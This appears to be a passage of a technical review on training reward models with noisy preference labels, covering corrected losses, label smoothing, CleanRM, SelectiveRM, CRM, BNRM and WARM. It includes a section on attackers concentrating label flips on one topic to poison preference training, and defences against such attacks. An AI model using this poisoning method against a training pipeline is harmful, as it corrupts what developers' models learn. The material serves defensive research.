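At a margin of 1, the standard loss is 0.313 on a correct label and 1.313 on a flipped one. With a flip rate of e = 0.2, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020 on a correct label and (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647 on a flipped one. The average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as the standard loss on a correct label.

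The corrected loss has a steeper slope than the standard loss on every label, and it does not identify or ignore the wrong ones. The slope rises from 0.731 to 1.064 on flipped labels and from 0.269 to 0.602 on correct labels, which are four times as common. Averaged over all labels, the net slope toward the correct preference is 0.269, exactly as with clean labels. Standard training on the same data gives only 0.069.

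### Negative losses, variance and an unknown flip rate

For the Bradley-Terry loss, ℓ(−m) is always ℓ(m) + m, so the corrected loss simplifies to

C(m) = ℓ(m) − m · e / (1 − 2e)

The second term keeps growing with the margin, so the loss has no lower limit. A model that can memorise every label can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins in favour of the answers labelled as preferred, including those whose labels were flipped. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it holds for any fixed reward model averaged over all possible flips, whereas training selects a model after seeing one particular set of flips.

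The corrected loss also varies more from label to label. At a margin of 1, its values for a correct and a flipped label differ by 1 / (1 − 2e), which is 1.67 at e = 0.2, 5 at e = 0.4 and 10 at e = 0.45. Going from 20% to 40% flips multiplies the variance by 13.5. The formula divides by zero at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

A wrong guess at the flip rate changes the result as well. If the developer assumes a rate of ê, the predicted probability with unlimited data is

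(q − ê) / (1 − 2ê)

Suppose again that q = 0.74 and the true flip rate is 0.2. Assuming a rate of 0.1 gives a predicted probability of 0.80, which only partly corrects for the flips. Assuming 0.25 gives 0.98, and the margin rises to 3.89 instead of the correct 2.20. Assuming 0.3 gives 1.1, an impossible probability, and the margin grows without limit.

Wang and colleagues propose a loss that cannot become negative. They put the flip formula inside the standard loss, so that the reward model predicts the clean probability and the formula converts it into the share of labels to expect. Apart from a constant, the loss is

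−log[ (1 − 2e) · σ(m) + e ]

This loss levels off when the model scores the response labeled worse far above the one labeled better. With e = 0.2, the slope never exceeds 0.333, and at a margin of −5 it is only 0.02, compared with 0.99 for the standard loss. This limits how much a single wrong label can change the model, but the model also learns little from a correct label if it strongly favors the wrong response.

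Wang and colleagues call their loss unbiased. It is unbiased in the sense that it reaches its minimum at the clean margin when e is right, but its average over the flips does not equal the clean loss. They also prove that if the true preference on every pair is certain, the loss still leads to the best solution when the developer overstates the noise. Under that assumption the ideal margin is infinite, so exaggerating it does no harm. If only 90% of people prefer the better answer, overstating the noise inflates the margin, as in the example above, though the order remains right.

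If preferences are certain, as they assume, overstating e also puts the minimum of the average corrected loss at an infinite margin in the right direction, so the corrected loss has the tolerance they argue it lacks. The real advantage of their loss is that it limits each label's influence when data are finite.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain. With strength s, the loss is

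(1 − s) · ℓ(m) + s · ℓ(−m)

The smoothed loss looks like the corrected loss with a plus sign in place of the minus sign. Smoothing adds s · m to the standard loss, which penalises wide margins, while the correction subtracts a multiple of m, which rewards them.

| Loss at a margin of 1, with e = s = 0.2 | Correct label | Flipped label | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
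| Corrected | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |
| Label smoothing | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |

Smoothing a clean label gives a loss of 0.513, the same as the average standard loss under 20% flips. Smoothing therefore has the same effect as label noise instead of removing it. When the data already contain flips, smoothing applies the flip formula a second time. In the example with p = 0.9, flips reduce the share from 0.90 to 0.74, and smoothing reduces the target to 0.644. The ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05 with flips, then to 0.59 with smoothing.

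Smoothing can still help a model that would otherwise memorise wrong labels. With s = 0.2, the loss on any single label is lowest at a margin of 1.39, and fitting the label more strongly raises the loss. This makes training more stable, but the margins are too small even with unlimited data.

### When each example has its own flip rate

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, extend the corrected loss to sample-dependent noise. They consider single answers labelled good or bad, not pairs, and allow one flip rate for good answers and another for bad ones. Their starting point is a formula for the harm done by standard training:

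expected loss on noisy labels = clean loss + average of [ flip rate × (loss on the wrong label − loss on the right label) ]

For preference pairs, the difference in brackets is the margin by which the model favours the truly better answer. A pair with a margin of 3 and a 5% flip rate adds 0.15 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.5 and a 40% flip rate adds 0.20. Standard training can lower this extra loss by shrinking or reversing the correct margins, especially where the flip rate is high.

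If the flip rate of every example were known, the developer could use it in place of e in the corrected loss. Pan and colleagues prove that the average would again equal the clean loss, as long as the two rates for each answer add up to less than one. Their result does not cover how much error remains when the rates are only estimates.

Noisy labels alone generally do not determine these rates. If 74% of the labels on a kind of pair favour A, the underlying preference for A could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 80% with 10% flipped, or 74% with none flipped. More labels from the same source would make the 74% estimate more precise but would not separate disagreement from error.

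Extra assumptions can determine the flip rate e. For example, if the noise is uniform and 20% of the labels are wrong on questions with an undisputed answer, then e is 0.2 everywhere. The Bradley-Terry model could also help in the example with three answers if people's choices follow it exactly and the noise is uniform, because the corrected margins then add up only at the right flip rate.

### What a small clean set adds

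A set of trusted labels provides the missing information. If careful annotators prefer A in 90% of similar pairs and the noisy labels do so in 74%, the flip rate is

e = (p − q) / (2p − 1) = 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2

The flip rate estimate is most accurate for clear preferences. With 100 trusted labels, a typical sampling error moves p from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.93, and the estimated flip rate to 0.18 or 0.22. For a close call with p = 0.6 and q = 0.56, a typical error moves p to 0.55 or 0.65, and the estimated flip rate to −0.1 or 0.3. Trusted labels are therefore least informative about the flip rate on close calls, where annotators make the most mistakes.

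CleanRM pools information across examples by training a model to estimate the flip rates, guided by trusted labels on similar answers. Pan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true rates if the preferences recovered from the noisy labels come to match the clean ones for each answer. The proof also assumes that the trusted set contains both truly good and truly bad answers close to every noisy example. Both kinds are needed because good answers can't be used to estimate how often bad ones are mislabelled. A small trusted set is unlikely to cover a varied collection of chatbot answers this thoroughly.

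The proof also does not fully apply to a dataset with one label per answer. To recover a preference, CleanRM reverses the flip formula. With both flip rates at 0.2, a label of 1 becomes (1 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33. These values average out correctly over many labels, but no single value equals a clean label of 1 or 0. The proof uses averages over labels that share the same true preference, which the algorithm cannot observe. It shows what would follow if training found a match, but not that training will find one.

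### The bound for discarding suspect labels

SelectiveRM, an earlier method from Pan and colleagues, avoids estimating flip rates. It compares the label on each example with the reward model's predictions for similar examples, and leaves out a chosen share of the data where the two fit worst. The team proves that

clean loss on the kept examples ≤ matching cost + noise remaining among the kept examples

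The derivation divides the difference between a prediction and the true preference into three steps: from the prediction for one example to the prediction for a similar one, from that second prediction to the recorded label, and from the recorded label to the truth. The matching cost covers the first two steps, and the remaining noise covers the third.

The proof assumes that similar texts have similar true scores and that the model also scores them similarly. It also assumes that the loss has a fixed maximum and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning the loss between two values is never more than the sum of the losses between each of them and a third value. Absolute error on a limited scale meets both conditions on the loss. Squared error violates the triangle inequality, since the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The Bradley-Terry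 loss has no maximum, so the theorem does not cover standard training on preference pairs.

The bound covers only the examples that SelectiveRM keeps, so a reward model could fit those perfectly and still be wrong about all the discarded ones. Discarding data also lowers the bound automatically, because both sides are sums over what remains. Pan and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the kept examples contain much less noise, since a wrong label usually conflicts with similar examples. They acknowledge that the argument may fail if errors follow a systematic pattern. It could also fail for a correct label that records an unusual preference.

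SelectiveRM works if similar answers deserve similar labels, while the CleanRM proof assumes nearly the opposite, that good and bad answers occur close together.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

Random flips are spread across the dataset, but an attacker can concentrate flips on one topic. If a topic makes up 1% of the data, flipping 1% of all labels is enough to reverse every label on it. A corrected loss that assumes a flip rate of e = 0.01 would offer almost no protection, because the flip rate on that topic is 100%.

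*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves guarantees that hold for any choice of up to K flips. It studies DPO for a simplified policy that relies on fixed numerical features of each answer. Flipping a pair's label then changes its gradient by an amount that depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. The same is true of a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. At a margin of 1, for example, a flip changes the slope of the loss from 0.269 in one direction to 0.731 in the other, a total change of 1. The total is the same at every margin.

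The defender can therefore calculate the possible damage from each flip without knowing which labels the attacker changed. The proposed defence removes the K pairs with the largest possible damage. With N pairs in total, let T be the combined damage of those K pairs and d the damage of the next largest. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from the clean one by at most

(K · d + T) / N + K · d / (N − K)

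The first term is the error from discarding clean data, and the second is the effect of any remaining flips. If N = 1,000, K = 100, T = 150 and d = 1, the bound is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. Without the defence, the attacker could change the gradient by at most T / N = 0.15. The bound with the defence is never lower than the bound without it, for any values of these parameters, so this formula does not prove that removing pairs helps.

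Removing clean pairs can do much less harm than the bound allows. In an experiment with 160,000 pairs from SHP, Yang and colleagues flipped the 30% that could do the most damage. The defence reduced the distance between the resulting policy and a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the most favourable test, since the defence removed exactly the pairs that the attacker had changed. Against an attack that aimed for a particular policy, combining the defence with a penalty for drifting from the starting model gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

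The guarantee also requires the defender to set K at least as high as the real number of flips, but setting it too high makes the defence discard more clean data than necessary.

### How noisy comparisons limit the gain

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses a broader question: how much a policy can improve, given a certain number of comparisons. In its mathematical model, the true quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve. The policy chooses an answer after seeing M comparisons, and a budget D limits how far it may drift from its starting point. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

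√( min( log M, D ) )

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. If the drift budget is not the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 12%.

The guarantee has the same form when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise. The proof compares about √(2M) answers with one another and ranks them by the share of comparisons they win. As M grows, each answer takes part in more comparisons, and the errors average out. For a finite dataset, noise lowers the guaranteed gain by a factor that depends on the size of the noise relative to the differences in quality, but the theorem does not specify that factor's value.

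The theorem does not cover uniform flips, although they would not change the expected ranking by share of wins. If flipping 30% of labels had the same effect as cutting the number of labels to about one sixth, 100,000 comparisons would be equivalent to 16,000, and the achievable gain would fall by about 8%. This rough estimate assumes well-chosen comparisons and errors that do not all point the same way.

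## Experiments with losses that correct or discard suspect labels

In most tests of these defences, researchers flip a known share of the training labels, train one reward model with the defence and another without it, and compare the two on clean labels. The researchers choose the pattern of errors, so a defence can do well simply because it suits that pattern.

### Flipping, softening and outliers

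In one of the first efforts, *Secrets of RLHF Part II* (2024), Wang and colleagues worked with real label errors. They defined a pair's preference strength as the average of its margins across ten reward models. Training on only the weakest 20% of pairs made a reward model worse, and training on only the next 20% left it at about chance.

The team therefore tried reversing the labels on the weakest 20%, and also softening them, which means training the model to treat the preference as uncertain. Softening is more cautious because it does less harm if the label was right. Both methods depend on the preference strengths, which come from models that learned from the same labels. If annotators share a bias, all ten models can learn it, and the biased labels will look strong.

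R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treats wrong labels as rare outliers. It gives every pair its own correction δ, which is zero or positive, and minimises

−log σ(margin + δ) + λ · δ

A positive δ reduces the loss on a label that the model fits poorly, but adds a penalty of λ per unit. Suppose λ is 0.4. A correct label with a margin of 1 needs no correction, and its slope stays at 0.269. For a flipped label with a margin of −1, the best correction is 1.41, which lowers the slope from 0.731 to 0.4. The slope never exceeds λ, which limits the effect of any single label. R3M's guarantee assumes that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, which rules out a constant noise rate such as 20%.

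### Two reward models that filter each other's data

A reward model could also discard the pairs on which it has the highest loss. The danger is that it keeps the labels that agree with its mistakes and discards those that would correct them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to avoid this with Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains two reward models together:

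1. Before each pass through the data, sort the pairs by margin, with the clearest first.
2. In each batch, let each model select the pairs on which it has the lowest loss.
3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected.
4. At the end, keep the model that does better on held-out data.

If a batch has ten pairs and the developer discards 20%, each model passes its eight lowest-loss pairs to the other. Some high-loss pairs in HH-RLHF are plainly mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery, and the label favours the answer that explains how.

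Zhang and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters on three datasets, after randomly flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, first for standard training and then for CRM.

| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% → 77.6% | 65.8% → 76.2% | 64.4% → 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% → 74.6% | 70.2% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 72.1% |
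| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% → 86.2% | 69.4% → 78.8% | 60.6% → 69.4% |

The headline gain of up to 9.94 points is for HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped. The gain was larger on the original labels, at 11.1 points, so the result on HH-RLHF is not evidence that CRM resists the added flips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CRM removes errors that were already in the data.

Skywork-Reward provides better evidence. Its makers had already filtered it carefully, and CRM gained only 2.3 points on the original labels but 9.4 points when 20% were flipped. Standard training lost 14.4 points on this dataset when 20% of labels were flipped but less than one point on HH-RLHF, so the robustness of standard training to random flips depends heavily on the dataset.

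The gains were also smaller on test pairs from the training dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, CRM scored 61.1% on HH-RLHF's own test set, 1.1 points more than standard training.

Another experiment on HH-RLHF separated the parts of the method, again measuring accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
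| One model that filters its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| One model, sorted data, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models that filter, unsorted data | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Full CRM | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

Sorting alone produced about 7 of the 10 to 11 points, although it discards nothing. Wrong labels tend to have small or negative margins, so sorting puts them near the end of each pass. Those labels would have less effect if the training steps are smaller by then, but no experiment tests this explanation. The single model that filtered its own data gained the least, which supports the concern that models reinforce their own mistakes.

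The benefit depends on more than having two models, since combining two independently trained reward models gave only 68.8% on RewardBench. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with CRM reached 77.2%, compared with 73.0% for one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that used slightly less computation.

CRM's filter misses some flipped labels and flags some correct ones. With 40% of labels flipped, 83% of the pairs in the top 40% by loss had flipped labels, compared with 78% under standard training. Discarding those pairs would leave about 11% of the remaining labels wrong, compared with about 15% using the standard model's filter. Random flips are also the easiest errors for this method to catch, because two models are unlikely to learn the same ones, whereas both can learn a bias that annotators share.

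### The corrected loss on preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested label smoothing and the corrected loss, which on average cancels the effect of uniform label flips. The table gives the average of five accuracy scores: one on RewardBench for each of the three datasets, and one each on HH-RLHF's and UltraFeedback's own test pairs.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
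|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Corrected loss | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| CRM | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected loss and label smoothing each gained about two points, even though they change the margins in opposite directions. With 40% flipped, both did slightly worse than standard training.

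The corrected loss may have failed at 40% noise because it has high variance and no lower bound, both known weaknesses at high noise rates.

### How SelectiveRM leaves labels out

SelectiveRM, which leaves out labels that conflict with predictions for similar answers, works on single answers labelled good or bad. Pan and colleagues run it as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding. Its parameters are frozen, so training does not change them.
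2. A small network predicts from the embedding how likely the answer is to be good.
3. A program computes the cost of matching every label in a batch with every prediction.
4. The program finds the cheapest way to match a chosen share of the labels, leaving the rest unmatched.
5. The small network learns from the matched labels only.

The cost of matching the label on answer i with the prediction for answer j is

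cost(i, j) = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + loss(label i, prediction j)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings. The first term is small when the answers are similar, and the second is small when the label fits the prediction.

Finding the best matching is an optimal transport problem, similar to shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. Ordinary transport must ship all the goods, but partial transport ships only a fixed share, so it can leave out the most expensive deliveries.

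Suppose a batch has four answers. A, B and C are nearly identical, and D is at a squared distance of 3 from each of them.

| Answer | Label | Predicted probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 0.9 |
| B | Good | 0.9 |
| C | Bad (flipped) | 0.9 |
| D | Bad | 0.1 |

Matching a label with the prediction for the same answer has a cost of 0.11 for A, B and D but 2.30 for C. C's label would fit D's prediction, but the distance between the two answers raises the cost of that match to 3.11. If the program has to match all four labels, the wrong one remains in training. If it has to match only three, the lowest-cost plan leaves out C's label. Without the distance term, C's label could replace D's without raising the total cost, and the program could not identify which "bad" label was wrong.

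The method depends on the network's own predictions, so it can also reinforce the network's mistakes. If the network had already memorised C's label and predicted 0.1, all four matches would have a loss of 0.11, and the program would have no basis for leaving C out.

Pan and colleagues measured the results with R-squared, which compares predictions with the clean test labels. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average label. With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM raised R-squared over standard training from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 other defences scored 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752, so existing methods already achieved much of the gain.

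Both parts of the objective helped. On HelpSteer, R-squared fell to 0.259 when the program had to match every label, and to 0.279 when it left out the distance between answers.

The team motivates SelectiveRM with sample-dependent noise, but its appendix describes the simulated noise using only two flip rates, one for good answers and one for bad ones. The reported noise rates go only up to 20%. On HelpSteer, the method's score fell slowly, from 0.376 at 5% noise to 0.308 at 20%.

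### How CleanRM estimates flip rates

CleanRM is a two-stage method that keeps all the noisy labels and uses a small trusted set to estimate their flip rates. Pan and colleagues made this set 5% of the training data.

In the first stage, a small network predicts two flip rates for each answer, one that applies if the answer is good and one if it is bad. A program uses these rates to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one, then matches the estimates with trusted labels on similar answers. The matching uses the same kind of cost as SelectiveRM but leaves nothing out. Training adjusts the network's flip rates to lower the total cost.

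In the second stage, the reward model trains on the noisy labels with the corrected loss, using each answer's own flip rates. Suppose 30% of the good answers of some kind are labeled "bad" and 10% of the bad ones are labeled "good". If half of these answers are good, a "bad" label is wrong 25% of the time and a "good" label 12.5% of the time. The corrected loss accounts for this difference, while a loss with a single flip rate would treat both labels alike.

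Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on the clean labels and used its predictions to set each label's chance of flipping. This produces sample-dependent noise, which is a harder test for SelectiveRM than its original one. The table gives R-squared on clean labels. TrainRef, which also uses the trusted labels, was the strongest of the 20 other defences compared.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
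|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on ratings | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with the flip formula inside the loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |

CleanRM had the highest R-squared on all three datasets, beating SelectiveRM by 0.025 to 0.057, but SelectiveRM used no trusted labels. SelectiveRM had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. This measure penalises large mistakes less than R-squared does.

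The comparison lacks an important control, a model trained on the trusted labels alone. Without it, it is unclear how much CleanRM learns from the noisy labels. PKU-SafeRLHF has about 118,000 rated answers, so 5% is nearly 6,000 clean labels, which might be enough to train a small network on top of a strong language model. The size of the trusted set may not matter much, since R-squared on UltraFeedback stayed above 0.47 with only a fifth of the trusted labels and a noise rate of 20%.

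Using one flip rate for all answers cut R-squared on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. This removed both the variation in flip rate between individual answers and the difference between good and bad answers, so the drop alone doesn't show which mattered. GLC, an older method that uses trusted labels to estimate a separate rate for each class, scored only 0.076 on HelpSteer. Separate rates for good and bad answers are therefore probably not enough, and the variation between individual answers seems to matter.

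None of the experiments compares the estimated flip rates with the true ones, although the researchers set the true rates themselves. This check would be useful because the estimates may depend heavily on how CleanRM rescales the matching costs within each batch. The matching formula turns a label of 1 into a value of at least 1 and a label of 0 into a value of at most 0, so raising the flip rates can only move these values further from the trusted labels. Without the rescaling, the cost would therefore be lowest when every estimated rate is zero. The method clearly improves the predictions, but it may not do so by recovering the true flip rates.

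The simulated noise also suits CleanRM. A reward model generated it from the text, so another network can learn to predict it from the text. A network could not predict errors caused by a tired annotator or a software bug this way.

### Single answers and a ready-made backbone

R-squared depends on the predicted values, whereas pairwise accuracy depends only on how they rank the answers. The published errors imply that about 10% of HelpSteer's test labels belong to the rarer class. Suppose the true labels are certain and 20% of the training labels are flipped at random. Standard training with unlimited data would predict 0.8 for every good answer and 0.2 for every bad one. All the good answers would rank above all the bad ones, but with that class balance R-squared would be only 0.56. A defence that moved the predictions to 1 and 0 would raise R-squared to 1 without changing the ranking of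 good answers over bad ones.

Standard training scored far below 0.56 on HelpSteer, so it had other problems too. One is that wrong labels can outnumber correct ones in a rare class. If 100 of 1,000 answers belong to the rarer class, flipping 20% of all labels leaves 80 of them correctly labeled and wrongly assigns 180 others to that class. About 69% of the answers with the rarer label would then be mislabeled.

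Neither SelectiveRM nor CleanRM has a published test on preference pairs, and Pan and colleagues list pairs as future work for CleanRM. They chose single answers partly because products can collect clicks and likes more easily than comparisons. Pairs would make the matching harder because two pairs are alike only if both of their answers are similar, which is less common than a match between two single answers.

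In their main experiments, both methods also had the advantage of starting from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model already trained on preference data. SelectiveRM froze this model and trained only a small network on its embeddings, so the flipped labels could not damage the embeddings. Pan and colleagues do not state whether they froze it for CleanRM. They probably did, since they trained for up to 600 passes at a high learning rate, which makes sense for a small network but not for a whole language model.

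The gains do not depend entirely on using a ready-made reward model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM raised R-squared by 0.130 with that model and by 0.087 to 0.104 with six general language models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA2 families. CleanRM raised it by 0.151 with the reward model and by 0.106 to 0.153 with four general models. These experiments do not show how well either method works when training on noisy labels updates the whole language model, as it does in most reward model training.

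### A score built from a few positive factors

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) limits what a reward model can learn from wrong labels without trying to find them. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the score as

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Here θ measures how strongly each factor is present in the answer, and Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of their values toward zero. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 on a factor for polite refusals, with a weight of 0.8, and 3.0 on a factor for long lists, with a weight of zero. The total is 1.6, and a longer list would not raise it.

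BNRM treats θ and Φ as uncertain and learns a probability distribution for each, with a penalty that pulls both distributions towards small values. Duan and colleagues multiply this penalty by only 0.00001 and report that BNRM still beats the baseline at extreme settings. The form of the score may therefore matter more than the strength of the penalty.

To test the effect of label noise, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 preference pairs at noise rates from 10% to 40%. At 40% noise, BNRM improved on standard training by up to 16.7%, roughly matching the results of standard training at 10–20% noise.

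As with CRM, BNRM had much of this advantage before anyone added noise. On the original labels, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out pairs, from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench and from 70.3% to 83.6% on HHH Alignment, a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With a newer Gemma model of similar size, the gain on RewardBench was 4.0 points instead of 8.0.

BNRM's scores also depended less on length. On a test in which the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for standard training and 0.12 for BNRM. This could help with noisy data, since Wu found that flipped labels strengthen length bias.

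### When the assumed noise rate is wrong

A developer who uses CRM or SelectiveRM has to decide how much data to discard, usually without knowing the noise rate. Zhang and colleagues varied this share for CRM on HH-RLHF and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Share of pairs discarded | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| 20% | 77.6% | 76.2% | 73.6% |
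| 30% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| 40% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 69.8% |

A poor choice lowered the score by up to 5.7 points, but every version still beat standard training by at least five points. Discarding as many pairs as had been flipped was not always best. When 40% of pairs were flipped, discarding 40% gave 69.8%, while discarding 30% gave 74.4%. The filter makes mistakes, so a higher quota also removes more correct labels, probably including many of the close comparisons that Wu found most important.

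For real data, Zhang and colleagues propose having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the pairs. In HH-RLHF that would be about 8,000 pairs, enough to measure the rate of disagreement to within about one percentage point. But some of the disagreement would reflect different tastes, so the developer could still overestimate the number of errors.

SelectiveRM uses Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate to set the share of labels it discards. Pan and colleagues found that performance was best when this share was close to the true noise rate. That works for their three test datasets, where they knew how many labels they had flipped. Cleanlab's estimate of 39% for HH-RLHF is probably much too high, so SelectiveRM would discard many correct labels there.

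## Experiments with averaging the weights of several reward models

Weight averaging doesn't require a guess at how many labels are wrong, as CRM and SelectiveRM do, or a set of trusted labels, as CleanRM does. The developer trains several reward models on the same noisy data in the standard way, then averages their weights. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method for reward models in January 2024 as WARM (weight averaged reward models). They argue that the merged model memorises fewer wrong labels.

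### How WARM works

WARM has five steps, one of them optional:

1. Take a pretrained language model and train it on good answers to the task.
2. Add the layer that produces the score, and train only that layer while the rest of the model stays fixed. This is called linear probing. Every run then starts with the same score layer.
3. Train several reward models from this starting point with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each run sees the pairs in a different order and uses slightly different settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps).
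4. Optionally, start the runs from copies of the language model saved at different points during step 1. This makes the runs more varied.
5. Average each parameter across the runs. If a parameter is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in three runs, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model.

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with preference labels from a large language model, PaLM-L. The reward models were much smaller, with about a billion parameters according to slides by Ramé and colleagues. In the main experiment, the team trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy and averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten. The test set was out-of-distribution because its 92,000 pairs of summaries came from different language models than the training summaries.

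### Why the runs need a shared start

WARM relies on a property called linear mode connectivity. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the parameters of two trained models, then for every λ between 0 and 1,

accuracy of (1 − λ)·φ₁ + λ·φ₂ ≥ (1 − λ) · accuracy of φ₁ + λ · accuracy of φ₂

If the inequality holds and the two models have accuracies of 76% and 74%, the model halfway between them must reach at least 75%, so it can still be worse than the better of the two. Researchers have observed the inequality in certain models, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for all of them.

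Averaging weights usually fails for models trained from scratch, and a tiny network with two internal units illustrates one reason. The first unit measures how accurate an answer is and contributes to the score with a weight of +1. The second measures how rude the answer is and contributes with a weight of −1. Another network has the same units in swapped positions, so it gives every answer the same score as the first network. When the two networks are averaged, each unit measures a mixture of accuracy and rudeness, but its weight in the score is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so every answer gets a score of zero.

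Ramé and colleagues note that the property also fails when two networks start from the same random parameters, so swapped units are not the whole explanation. Pretraining helps because it leaves the model close to a good solution, so later training changes the parameters less and the runs stay near one another. Linear probing has a similar purpose, because a random score layer would cause large early changes to the rest of the model. In the slides, weight averaging matched or beat a prediction ensemble except when the team skipped linear probing.

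With the original labels, the inequality held for reward models, but the gains were small. When the team merged two runs, the plotted accuracies for single models, merged models and prediction ensembles all lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Merging two runs worked better than merging two saved copies from one run, probably because the copies were too similar. With up to ten runs, chosen in various orders, the accuracies lay between about 75.2% and 76.8%.

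### Flipping a quarter of the labels

To test robustness to wrong labels, the team flipped 25% of the training labels at random and trained two reward models with identical settings but different data orders. It then compared the single models, their weight average and an ensemble that averages their scores. The team reported the results only as plots, so the table gives the approximate range each plot covers.

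| Test pairs | Range of accuracies | Weight average vs. single models | Weight average vs. ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with flipped labels | 45–49% | Lower | Lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4–90.2% | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Held-out pairs, same kind of summary | 76.6–77.8% | Higher | Similar or slightly higher |
| Out-of-distribution pairs | 70.8–71.6% | Higher | Higher |

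The comparison with single models uses the average of the two. In the first row, accuracy means agreement with the flipped label, so a lower figure is better.

A model that ranks 77% of new pairs correctly and has memorised nothing would agree with a flipped label about 23% of the time. These models agreed 45% to 49% of the time, so they had memorised many of the wrong labels. Weight averaging lowered this rate by at most four points, less than a fifth of the excess over 23%, so the merged model still contains most of the memorised errors.

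Accuracy on new kinds of summary improved by less than one point. Flipping the labels had lowered it by much more, since similar models trained on the original labels scored about 76% on this test, roughly five points higher. Ramé and colleagues describe weight averaging as "far better" than the ensemble here, but the whole plot covers only 0.8 points. The difference is small but probably real, because sampling error on 92,000 pairs is only about 0.15 points and the team found the same pattern in other pairs of runs.

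The choice of runs seems to matter more than merging them. In eight further comparisons, agreement with the flipped labels ranged from about 32% to 58%, probably because some runs used higher learning rates than others. The pair that memorised least appears to have scored between 71.8% and 72.6% on out-of-distribution summaries, so even its lowest score was higher than the merged model's in the main comparison. A developer might gain as much by training a single model at a lower learning rate, but the experiment did not test this.

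The label flips were also uniform, and each average included only two models. Ramé and colleagues did merge six models when they trained policies on flipped labels, but that test measures the policy's answers, not the reward model's accuracy.

### What the runs share and what each memorises

Ramé and colleagues explain the result by arguing that weight averaging keeps what all the runs learned and weakens what only some of them learned. Suppose a reward model uses two parameters to respond to a cue, such as a certain phrase. One detects the cue and the other converts the detection into points, so the cue's effect on the score is the product of the two. Both parameters are 1 in runs that have learned the cue and 0 in runs that have not.

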